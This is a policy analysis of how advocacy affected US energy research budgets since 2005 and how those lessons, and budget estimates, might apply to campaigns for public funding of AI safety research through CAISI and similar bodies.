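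One widely used invention could achieve that, so ARPA-E is a reasonable bet even if most of its projects fail. But the same calculation would justify almost any energy research program of this size. Congress cannot use it to judge whether ARPA-E spends the money better than the Office of Science or the small-business grants would.

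## Judging whether the campaigns changed budgets

Federal spending on energy research has risen a good deal since 2005, though it never came close to what campaigners requested. The campaigns deserve credit only for any increase that Congress would not have provided anyway, and nobody has measured that well.

### Requests and results

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) compiles the government's official research figures. Its energy total covers research, development and research facilities but leaves out most of the Energy Department's basic science. The table gives the totals from NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) in billions of 2020 dollars. The amounts are approximate because they were converted using the GDP price index.

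| Fiscal year | Energy research | Fiscal year | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.7 | 2016 | 3.8 |
| 2006 | 1.6 | 2017 | 3.7 |
| 2007 | 2.4 | 2018 | 4.4 |
| 2008 | 2.5 | 2019 | 4.5 |
| 2009 | 4.5, including 1.9 from the stimulus | 2020 | 4.5 |
| 2010 | 3.0 | 2021 | 4.3 |
| 2011 | 2.6 | 2022 | 6.4 |
| 2012 | 2.5 | 2023 | 5.6 |
| 2013 | 2.6 | 2024 | 5.2 |
| 2014 | 2.6 | 2025 | 4.9 |
| 2015 | 3.4 | 2026 (request) | 1.6 |

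By this measure, spending almost tripled between FY2005 and FY2025. Starting in 2005 makes the campaign look more effective, because spending was then near the bottom of its long decline since 1978. In Gallagher and Anadon's broader figures, spending appears to have doubled since the early 2000s.

The campaigners' requests included basic energy science, so it is fairer to compare them with Gallagher and Anadon's total that also includes it, which was $7.8 billion in FY2025. All amounts below are in billions of 2020 dollars.

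| Request | Starting point | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business leaders (2010), existing kinds of program | 6.2 | 15.6 by about 2015 | 7.8 in FY2025 |
| Business leaders (2010), full $16 billion request | 6.2 | 20.8 by about 2015 | 7.8 in FY2025 |
| Sivaram and colleagues (2020), all agencies | 8.9 | 25 by FY2026 | just under 10 in FY2025 |
| Business leaders (2010), ARPA-E | 0 | 1.3 by about 2015 | 0.28 in FY2026 |

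The third result is a rough estimate. It assumes that agencies outside the Energy Department still spend the $1.9 billion that Sivaram and colleagues counted for FY2020, and that the researchers' target was in 2020 dollars.

The business leaders wanted existing programs to grow by $9.4 billion in five years, but the programs grew by about $1.6 billion in fifteen. ARPA-E's largest regular budget, adjusted for inflation, was in FY2020 and was a third of what the business leaders had requested for the agency.

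A campaign can also succeed by preventing a cut, which these tables don't show. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Federal Energy Innovation Investment* calculates that Congress cut energy research by 2.6 percent in FY2026, when the president had proposed cutting it by 32.5 percent. David Hart, one of its two authors, had also helped write the tripling request. NCSES, which defines energy research more narrowly, counts the same proposal as a 67 percent cut, so the size of the cut avoided depends on the definition. Congress also often ignores presidential requests, so the proposed budget is a poor guide to what would have happened without advocates.

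### How much of the money was one-off

The tripling request looks much more successful if the infrastructure law of 2021 is counted. *Further Energizing Innovation in Fiscal Year 2023* (Chong and Hart 2022) estimated that the Energy Department could have over $19 billion for clean energy research, development and demonstration that year. The president had requested $10.5 billion of this from the annual budget, and most of the rest was infrastructure money. Steady growth towards $25 billion would have required only about $14 billion in FY2023, so for a year or so the campaign was ahead of schedule. The annual budget alone was well behind, with growth of about 10 percent in FY2022, judging from Chong and Hart's percentages.

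Little of the one-off money was for research. Rhodium Group's *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation* found that the infrastructure law and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the department $85 billion for energy innovation, more than five times the annual budgets for the same programs over three years. All but $3 billion was for demonstration and deployment, where the evidence that public money works is weakest.

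Congress and the administration have since taken some of it back:

- The July 2025 cancellation of money from the 2022 law covered uncommitted balances rather than a stated sum, so the loss depended on how fast officials had signed awards.
- In the FY2026 law, Congress moved part of the infrastructure money into annual programs. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* complained that it should have returned the money to the Treasury instead of giving it to nuclear projects.
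- For FY2027 the president asked Congress to cancel another $15.2 billion of the department's infrastructure money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress had not agreed by early December 2026.

The second step makes the FY2026 budget look better than it was. New money for the renewables office fell by 44 percent, yet the Council on Foreign Relations puts the drop in the office's research funding at only 11.3 percent. The transferred infrastructure money presumably accounts for most of the difference. Once it runs out, appropriators will have to provide new money to keep those programs at the same size.

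### Rival explanations

The official series has four clear rises. Several other things could explain each of them.

| Possible cause | FY2007–2008 | FY2009 | FY2015–2020 | FY2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession spending | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Rising oil prices | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Competition with China | Weak | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Democrats gaining power | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
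| Advocacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Advocates were at work throughout, so their presence can't explain why the money came in some years and not in others. At most, they influenced how Congress used opportunities that other events created. The clearest case is the 2009 stimulus, which was a response to the recession. ARPA-E's supporters already had a law in place when Congress wanted to spend quickly. After the stimulus, official spending fell almost to its FY2008 level and stayed there until FY2014.

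The rise in spending from FY2015 is the best evidence that the campaign raised budgets. Oil was cheap for much of the period, there was no recession until 2020, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress for the first four years. From 2017 the president asked for deep cuts. The jump in FY2015 itself may partly reflect how spending was classified, since ARPA-E's budget did not change that year, but spending kept rising afterwards.

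Congress was also spending more on research in general. From FY2015 to FY2019, energy research grew by 41 percent before adjusting for inflation, according to NCSES. Other civilian research grew by 18 percent, and health research, which has a much stronger lobby, grew by 28 percent. So more than half of energy's growth was beyond the general trend. Advocacy may explain some of that difference, and so may worry about China. These two causes are almost impossible to separate because the campaigners made China one of their main arguments.

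Party control seems to affect which technologies get money more than it affects the total. In FY2026, under Republican control, funding for nuclear research rose by 23.5 percent while funding for renewables research fell. The Council on Foreign Relations considers shifts of this size normal when power changes hands.

### Evidence from other countries

Comparing countries should help, because they had different politics but faced the same oil price. *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* (Meckling and colleagues, 2022) examined eight economies, including China and India, from 2000 to 2018, and tested crisis, cooperation and competition as possible drivers.

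Clean energy research budgets jumped around the time that countries joined Mission Innovation, the 2015 agreement to double spending. Competition with China in clean technology was associated with slower, steadier growth. On average across eight economies, stimulus spending after the financial crisis raised budgets only for fossil fuels and nuclear power. The United States was an exception, as renewables and efficiency also got large sums there in 2009, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* Oil prices explained less than many people expect. Clean energy research kept growing after 2008 even as oil became cheaper, according to the University of Cambridge.

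Spending increases from stimulus programs also tended not to last. Climate Policy Lab's *Two decades of global energy RD&D data shows greening trend* found that only a handful of countries, including China, Germany, South Korea and Britain, maintained them after the programs ended.

These results are somewhat encouraging for advocates, since Bill Gates had pressed for more public research money before the Paris launch of Mission Innovation. But eight economies are a small sample, and the budget increases could have led countries to join rather than the other way round, since a government that already plans to spend more has good reason to sign a pledge to do so.

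#### Did Mission Innovation double anything?

Most members missed the target, though the sources disagree about how badly. Mission Innovation reports that its members were spending $5.8 billion more a year after five years, and that six had doubled their investment: Britain, Canada, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway. ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023) found that spending rose only 16 percent across the 19 members with data. It counted Britain as the only success and found that six countries had cut their spending.

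Part of the disagreement comes from members reporting their own progress. ITIF's *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) compared those reports with data from the International Energy Agency for 2015 to 2018. Members claimed an increase of $4.6 billion, but the agency's data showed $2.6 billion. Members needed an increase of $9 billion to be on course.

Mission Innovation fell short of its pledge to double budgets, even by its own figures. It claims a total of $18 billion in additional spending over the five years, whereas ITIF's *Mission Critical* (2022) calculates that a real doubling would have produced more than $50 billion. ITIF also found four countries that doubled their budgets, and two of them, New Zealand and Slovakia, had never signed the pledge.

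The United States had promised to double its spending from about $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion, and it reached $8.9 billion in FY2020. If the figures are comparable, that is about 40 percent of the promised increase, most of it delivered under a president who opposed it. This may still be worth a lot. Campaigners used few resources on the pledge, and even part of a doubling across two dozen governments is more than most think tanks can hope to influence.

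### Putting a price on advocacy

Let's Fund and Founders Pledge, two organizations that advise donors, have tried to estimate what such campaigns are worth. Let's Fund raises money from the public for policy work, and Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

#### Let's Fund and the think tank behind the tripling request

Since 2019 Let's Fund has raised about $1 million from about 2,000 donors for the clean energy center at ITIF, where two people who wrote the tripling request worked. Its appeal, *Crowdfunding for effective climate policy*, argued that increasing research budgets is easier than taxing carbon because rich countries can do it without waiting for an international agreement.

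Its first model, *Cost-effectiveness of Clean Energy R&D policy research*, multiplies a research budget by a possible increase and by the chance that ITIF's work would cause it:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual research budget | $7.1 billion | $11.1 billion | $15 billion |
| Possible increase | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that ITIF causes it | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
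| Added research money per dollar given | $0.40 | $37 | $1,500 |

The high estimate is about 4,000 times the low one. The spreadsheet labels the chance that ITIF causes the increase "subjective input". A more detailed calculation, which traces the effects of research through energy prices to emissions, was never finished and still shows formula errors.

In its 2024 retrospective, *Impact of our $1M crowdfunded grant*, Let's Fund assumed that ITIF's center had caused between 0.1 and 10 percent of a $10 billion to $100 billion increase in research and demonstration spending. It also assumed that a dollar of research avoids about ten times as much carbon as a dollar of deployment. On these assumptions, the center would have avoided half a billion tons at about 0.2 cents a ton. Giving the donors a tenth of the credit raised the cost to 2 cents a ton.

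The case for ITIF's influence rests mostly on people and timing. Varun Sivaram, who co-wrote the tripling request, joined the staff of John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, in January 2021. Another co-author moved to the Energy Department that May, and the infrastructure law passed in November. This is good evidence that ITIF had access, but little evidence of which dollars would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Estimates of the increase also differ. Let's Fund counted $42 billion in the infrastructure law, including money for battery supply chains, while Hausman's count of research and demonstration projects was about half that. Congress and the administration have taken back part of the one-off money since the evaluation appeared.

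In the comments on Let's Fund's evaluation, Vasco Grilo pointed out that one version of the model gave the center 5 percent of the credit on average and another gave it 0.4 percent, a difference that alone changes the answer 12.5-fold. Hauke Hillebrandt, who wrote the evaluation, agreed that this was its weakest part and said that both figures were "roughly valid".

Johannes Ackva of Founders Pledge also distrusted the numbers but thought the grant had been an excellent bet. His reasons were that ITIF had told him in 2020 that the campaign had transformed its fundraising, and that the Biden administration was about to make many decisions on energy innovation. His argument is more persuasive than the model because it is based on facts that outsiders can partly check. But he is not neutral, since Founders Pledge funds similar advocacy itself.

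#### Founders Pledge and a tax credit

Founders Pledge's best-known estimate concerns a tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide, known as 45Q, which Congress enlarged in 2018. It is not a research budget, but the reasoning is the same. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021), in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, made these assumptions about the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that campaigned for it:

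- The campaign cost about $4 million.
- There was a 95 percent chance that other groups would have pushed the credit anyway.
- Otherwise, the larger credit would have come two years later.
- There was a 50 percent chance that the credit had no effect on carbon capture.

They estimated a cost of $1.63 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided in the United States. Including the benefit of cheaper carbon capture for the rest of the world reduced this to $0.11. They call their assumptions very conservative and their estimates "clearly wrong", and say that an advocacy project's true cost might be anywhere from $0.001 to $10 per ton.

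A commenter on *Climate recommendations in EA* argued that the campaign for the credit might even have done more harm than good. He calculated that at $85 a ton, the rate the nonprofit later sought, a coal plant capturing 80 percent of its emissions would earn 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could keep open some plants that wind power would otherwise replace. He also doubted that a nonprofit made much difference when coal companies were lobbying for the same credit. A defender of the credit replied that its real value was in developing carbon capture for cement and other heavy industry. Founders Pledge answered that its grants had never depended on the estimate.

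The first objection is important because a conservative estimate of an effect can still get its direction wrong. Halving a positive estimate leaves it positive, even if the true effect is negative.

Ackva and colleagues argue that donors need to know only which option is better, not exactly how good each one is. This reasoning works for choosing between two advocacy groups if the same errors affect both. It works less well for comparing advocacy with, say, planting trees, because only the advocacy estimate requires guessing how much credit a campaign deserves for an act of Congress. That estimate has a 10,000-fold range, so the comparison still depends on the guess.

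### A worked example

All these estimates use some version of one formula:

Value per dollar given = (added budget × campaign's share of the credit × social value per public dollar) ÷ campaign's cost

The inputs below are illustrations, not findings. The added budget is the total over all years, and the social value is net of the public dollar spent.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
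| Added budget | $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Share of the credit | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Social value per public dollar | $0.50 | $1 | $3 |
| Cost of the campaign | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Value per dollar given | $0.01 | $3.33 | $750 |

In the middle case, 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million, and dividing by the $30 million cost gives $3.33. To see which input matters most, one can change each in turn and keep the others at their middle values:

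| Input changed | Result with its low value | Result with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Added budget | $0.33 | $16.67 |
| Share of the credit | $0.33 | $33.33 |
| Social value per public dollar | $1.67 | $10.00 |
| Cost of the campaign | $2.00 | $5.00 |

The share of the credit has the largest effect and the least evidence behind it. Economists have at least studied the value of public research, which is another of the inputs. A donor can instead calculate how much credit the campaign needs to break even. With the other inputs at their middle values, it needs 0.3 percent, or $30 million out of $10 billion. That share seems easy to justify for a group that helped write the proposal Congress adopted, but much harder for the tenth organization to sign a letter.

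The high case is less plausible than any of its parts. The biggest increases came from emergency and infrastructure laws, which had many powerful supporters, so the campaigns usually deserve a smaller share of the credit when the increase is large. Ackva and colleagues warn against multiplying uncertainties that are connected in this way.

The social value of a campaign can also be close to zero. If appropriators take the money from the Office of Science to stay under their spending ceiling, the campaign has gained only the difference in value between the two programs.

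### A new agency or a bigger budget?

The added budget depends on how long a gain lasts. Congress has appropriated about $6 billion for ARPA-E since 2009. If nobody else would have created the agency, the whole amount counts as added budget. If someone else would have created it two years later, as Founders Pledge assumed for the tax credit, only about $0.7 billion counts.

ARPA-E has lasted much longer than the rest of the 2009 stimulus. A president who wants to close an agency has to ask Congress openly, which gives the agency's defenders a specific proposal to oppose. A few years of inflation can erase an increase in an existing program's budget without anyone voting to end it.

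Although ARPA-E has survived, its budget has fared worse than federal energy research funding as a whole. After inflation, the agency's budget grew by 24 percent between FY2015 and FY2025, while total funding grew by 43 percent. In FY2026 Congress cut the agency's budget by 24 percent but cut total funding very little.

Other new institutions have done worse than ARPA-E. The infrastructure law created an Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations to build large first-of-a-kind projects, and Congress gave it no new money for FY2026, according to *DOE FY2026 Energy Funding*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI. The office had far more money than ARPA-E ever did, but it depended on a single law and a few very large awards. ARPA-E also began with one-time funding, but it was in the regular budget by FY2011, and its many small grants gave universities and companies across the country a reason to defend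 it.

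## Using the same approach to seek public money for AI safety research

In late 2026 the campaign for public AI safety research was at roughly the same stage as the campaign for ARPA-E after the November 2006 elections. It had supporters in both parties and several bills, but very little money. Unlike the ARPA-E campaign, it already had a small government office to build on.

Much of the public money sought for AI safety research would pay for testing rather than research. Testers measure what a particular model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Safety researchers look for ways to make models reliable and controllable, or to detect when a model is not. The two overlap because designing a good test is often an unsolved research problem. But a country could test every new model thoroughly and still not know how to fix the problems it found.

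### What governments spend

The main US body for AI safety is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For FY2026, appropriators told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the center's working budget at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

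ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), though most proposals still call it CAISI.

The president requested $27 million for the center in FY2027 according to the think tank, or $28 million according to slides from NIST (2026). In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, AI is the only program the administration wanted to expand, from $56 million to $73 million. NIST's total budget would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million, though two-thirds of that drop is money for one-time projects that members of Congress had added the year before.

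The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, received $8.75 billion for FY2026. The president requested about $4.0 billion for FY2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Some of NSF's money supports work on trustworthy AI, but the total doesn't show how much. Congress also provided $30 million in FY2026 for a pool of computing and data that is open to AI researchers generally, including those who work on safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the funding.

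The Energy Department spends far more on AI than NIST does, mostly to develop and use it. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $889 million for AI in FY2026 and a request for $1,969 million for FY2027. Of that request, $1.2 billion would go to a new office to run the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The administration wants to take this money from unspent infrastructure funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

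A little of this work helps with safety, such as methods for verifying AI systems used in science. But counting the Genesis Mission as safety research would be the same mistake as counting weatherization grants as energy research. ARPA-E alone spent $117.5 million on AI-related projects in FY2025, nearly twelve times what Congress allowed CAISI.

Britain spends more on AI safety than the United States does. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, which implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and does research as well as testing.

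It also leads a joint grant fund. According to UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The funders include:

- government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia
- OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services
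- philanthropic organizations such as Schmidt Sciences

Another funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British agency modeled, like ARPA-E, on DARPA. In 2024 it also set aside £59 million for its own program, Safeguarded AI, on mathematical guarantees of safe behavior. The European Union's most distinctive contribution is a requirement in its AI Act that developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them and reduce serious risks at their own expense.

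Private funders can easily outspend CAISI. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. AI companies rarely publish their safety spending separately from their other research spending, so nobody can reliably say how far they outspend governments.

### Who is asking for more

In April 2026, 26 organizations wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and CAISI, without specifying an amount. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they based their request mostly on competitiveness and on keeping America's lead in AI. The signers include Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, the think tank Third Way and the safety research group FAR.AI. None of the leading AI developers signed in its own name.

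Others have named one:

| Source of the figure | Per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, a House bill | $20 million | CAISI |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" version | $26 million | CAISI |
| President's FY2027 request | $27 million to $28 million | CAISI |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million | Testing, emergency advice and safety research |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" version | $84 million | CAISI |
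| Jay Obernolte, sponsor of H.R. 9363 | close to $100 million | CAISI |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | CAISI |

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, is the plan that most clearly includes research. It would assign 40 to 60 percent of an enlarged center's staff to technical work, including alignment and interpretability. It also proposes $155 million to $275 million for setup, mainly because some tests need a computing facility that could withstand attack by a foreign government. A fellow in a part-time, six-month program wrote the memo, so proposals of this kind cost very little to produce.

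Two other efforts deal with research itself. In a separate memo, the Federation of American Scientists asked the White House science office and NSF to name AI assurance and security as research priorities, which would steer existing money toward them. H.R. 6402, another House bill, would create grants for safe AI research, according to Congress.wiki's summary.

As in energy, several of these organizations share funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported the Institute for Progress and FAR.AI, among others. Shared funding doesn't make their arguments worse, but a congressional aide should not treat the 26 signatures as independent judgments.

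### How much of the economic case carries over

Both parts of the argument for public energy research apply to AI safety. A company that finds a better way to detect deception in its models helps its rivals as soon as it publishes. And if a model causes a disaster, most of the damage falls on people who never bought it, as with pollution. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore do too little safety research.

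The case for public money is weaker for AI safety than for energy in one respect. Utilities spent almost nothing on research, whereas AI developers are rich, employ many of the best safety researchers and have their own reasons to want reliable products. Lee Raymond's objection to ARPA-E, that public money would compete with private money for scarce scientists, is therefore stronger for AI safety. Howell studied small energy grants, but there appears to be no similar study of AI safety grants that could show whether public money adds research or just replaces research companies would have funded.

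#### Results without a market

ARPA-E's teams could hope that someone would eventually buy a better battery, but much AI safety research has no such buyer. A method that stops a coding assistant from deleting files will sell, because customers notice deleted files. But customers could not tell whether a method had lowered the chance of losing control of a future model from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it would be hard to sell.

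When it launched the Alignment Project, the British government argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". The project also offers venture capital to startups. The adoption argument is a good one to use with a finance ministry, but it applies best to faults that customers can see. There is no market for fixing the faults they can't see, which strengthens the case for public funding but makes it much harder to get finished research used. An energy inventor who can't find customers can wait for a carbon price, and safety researchers would need a similar push from regulators, insurers or large buyers.

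#### Results that make AI more capable

Some safety research speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to align models with what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular products.

One reply is that the same work often makes a system both safer and more useful, and that funders shouldn't reject work on reliability because people will use the system more. This holds for everyday errors but is less reassuring if faster progress is itself the danger. A funder can reduce the problem by asking applicants, as ARPA-E does, why no one else will pay for the work. Applicants whose project would make a model much more useful should struggle to answer, because a developer would have good reason to fund it.

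NIST makes a competitiveness argument in its slides, saying that the larger CAISI budget would help to "accelerate AI innovation" and promote American dominance over foreign competitors. Campaigners who win money with this argument can expect Congress to ask later how much innovation the money produced.

### A sample request

AI campaigners have already used the kinds of comparison that made the energy requests look arbitrary. The Institute for Progress notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the national budget. These comparisons suggest that $84 million is easily affordable and low by British standards, but they don't show what the money would achieve.

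Proposing very large totals has not worked either. In 2024, a Senate group led by Chuck Schumer proposed $32 billion for AI. Zvi noted in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that the proposal listed "foundational trustworthy AI topics" alongside government adoption of AI and AI for general science. CAISI and its predecessor received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

The think tank's $84 million figure is sounder because it comes from a list of tasks. The think tank assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. The four main areas of work come to $52 million, and the rest covers support staff, contractors and computing. Its formula allots only about $6 million to computing, which looks low for an office that has to run the largest models repeatedly.

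None of this pays for a large grant program. The request below is only for research grants, in addition to whatever Congress gives CAISI for testing. The first benchmark for the budget is the cost of individual projects. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, or $600,000 at the exchange rate used when it began, and ARPA-E's average grant is $2.5 million.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
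|---|---|---|
| Standard grants | 100 × $600,000 | $60 million |
| Larger projects | 10 × $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Computing for grant winners | assumed | $15 million |
| Running the program | $1 for every $4 above, as at ARPA-E | $25 million |
| Total | | $125 million |

The second benchmark is a share of the government's overall AI spending. The Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5 percent of its budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of its work. For AI, 5 percent of the Energy Department's FY2027 request would be $98 million, and 5 percent of what it received for FY2026 would be $44 million.

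A reasonable request would therefore be $50 million for FY2028, rising to $100 million by FY2030. The first amount is close to 5 percent of current spending, and the second is slightly less than the full list of projects would cost.

Both benchmarks have weaknesses. The number of grants is a guess about how many good applicants exist, and the 5 percent share is based on precedent, not on evidence of need. Doubling in two years is also much faster than the growth that looked risky for energy research. The sums are small, but there are also few experienced researchers, so the program should be allowed to carry money over if it can't find enough good projects. Scaling up the Alignment Project the way the Institute for Progress scaled up Britain's institute would have given about $380 million, which would be much harder to spend well.

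### What kind of institution

A new agency modeled on ARPA-E would be attractive because its program directors could back ideas that reviewers dispute. This would suit alignment research, which has many competing approaches and little agreement about which will work.

The features most worth copying are ARPA-E's separate budget line and its direct access to the energy secretary. CAISI has no such protection so far. The phrase "up to $10 million" sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could lawfully spend less. In April 2026 officials hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the center's acting director. ABC News also reported that officials had asked the staff to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the center more money, while others fear it could let the White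 House soften findings the industry dislikes.

This is closer to Homeland Security's copy of DARPA, whose superiors controlled its money, than to ARPA-E. H.R. 9363 would at least establish the center in law. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name.

Putting the research grants inside CAISI would still be a mistake. A testing office needs quick access to companies and good relations with them, while a research funder needs patience and should be willing to support work that embarrasses those companies. NSF already makes grants to universities and could run a separate program with its own directors. But the program would then depend on an agency whose budget the president wants to halve.

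#### Companies hold the models and the computers

A university team with an ARPA-E grant could build its own battery, but a team studying the most advanced AI models can't build one, and often can't examine one closely unless the developer agrees. Even the secure government cluster proposed in the federation's plan would have only 128 to 512 advanced processors, and the federation notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a cluster of 200,000.

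Agreements can narrow the gap. NIST has announced arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before release and do joint research. The Alignment Project gives its researchers cash and computing time, and companies among its funders supply some of the computing time. Much useful work needs only smaller or openly available models. The federation's plan wouldn't need thousands of processors, because examining a finished model takes far less computing than training one.

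However, these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end them when the results become awkward. Researchers who rely on free computing from a developer also have a reason to avoid annoying it. More grant money can't solve this, but Congress could solve part of it by requiring developers to give qualified, publicly funded researchers secure access. This requirement would cost the government little but would face much more opposition than a grant.

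#### Joint funds

Gates brought private investors into the energy campaign by offering to finance the stage after public research. AI safety funders can go further and help pay for the public research itself. The UK's Alignment Project began with £15 million in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 its funding had passed £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

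Congress could make this easier by passing the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation that could accept private money for NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships, but Congress would still have to fund the core staff through appropriations.

A company that contributes to a joint fund could influence research on systems like its own, and OpenAI supplied about a fifth of one such fund. A public body should choose the projects, and no company should be able to see or veto an application. Joint funds also may not last. Capacity expected a second round of grants later in 2026, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar program that year.

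### Executives with an interest in the rules

Business leaders gave the energy campaign access that scientists lacked, and AI executives have it too. In June 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met the Speaker of the House and other members of Congress. He wanted them to spend more on AI testing at the Commerce Department and to reject proposals to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported.

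Members of the energy council stood to gain from some of the programs they recommended. Altman's request raises a different concern, that public money might be a way to avoid regulation. A developer would find a government that only tests models much more convenient than one that can also stop their release. The timing adds to this concern. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal AI law that same week, a day after the president's AI order asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing.

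There is also evidence that OpenAI is seeking much more than money. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed the company to seeking mandatory national safety requirements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, these would include reporting incidents, monitoring models for misalignment and passing alignment evaluations before deployment. Whether this commitment conflicts with Altman's position in June depends on who decides that a model has passed. If the company decides, OpenAI can support the requirement and still oppose government approval.

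The draft Great American AI Act shows how a funding request can become part of a bargain. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and block state laws on the development of AI models for the same length of time. It would also require large developers to write risk plans and report serious incidents. Whether safety campaigners accept or refuse the package, they should judge the $300 million and the loss of state laws separately. One test of an executive's motives is whether he would support the same funding in a bill that did not block state laws.

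Companies that use AI but do not build the most advanced models may be better messengers. Banks, hospitals and insurers share the losses when a system fails, and they have less reason to fear rules on developers. They could speak as customers, as Ben Fowke of Xcel did for energy.

Republican support also matters while a Republican is president. Obernolte is a Republican, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him at a July hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is a warmer response than ARPA-E got from the Bush administration.

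### From a bill to a grant

The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill authorizes funding, so the center would still need an appropriation. It could go unfunded at first, as ARPA-E did for a year and a half. The bill's $20 million is also less than the president requested, which could hurt the center if appropriators treat the figure as a limit. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need.

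In other words, he lacked a costed proposal that he trusted. The Institute for Progress had published a costed proposal. The energy campaign's experience suggests that the next step is to get an estimate from a body with more standing in Congress, such as the National Academies.

#### The Congress of January 2027

Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November 2026. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said in June that she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million. If she becomes chair, she will be in much the same position as Bart Gordon was in 2007, with a new majority, a bill from the previous Congress and a Republican president.

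Gordon got his law within eight months but no money for it under that president. The prospects look somewhat better this time because the administration has asked for more money and senators of both parties have sponsored AI standards legislation. The bill published by the US Senate (2026), for example, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

Getting the money appropriated is a separate problem. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST, but gives no figure for CAISI. The text was still a committee draft on 12 November. Until Congress finishes the bill, a stopgap law will probably keep CAISI's funding near $10 million. Anyone seeking another $100 million should also expect opposition from people who fear it will come out of their own budgets. NIST's FY2027 request cut quantum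 research by $30 million and biotechnology by $20 million while increasing AI funding, so NIST's other scientists have the same worry that the Office of Science once had about ARPA-E.

#### Is four years too slow?

ARPA-E announced its first awards four years after the National Academies proposed it, and few people in AI would plan research on that schedule. The administration's FY2027 budget request was out of date before Congress could act on it. The Institute for Progress points out that the administration prepared it before two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed a marked jump in cyberattack ability.

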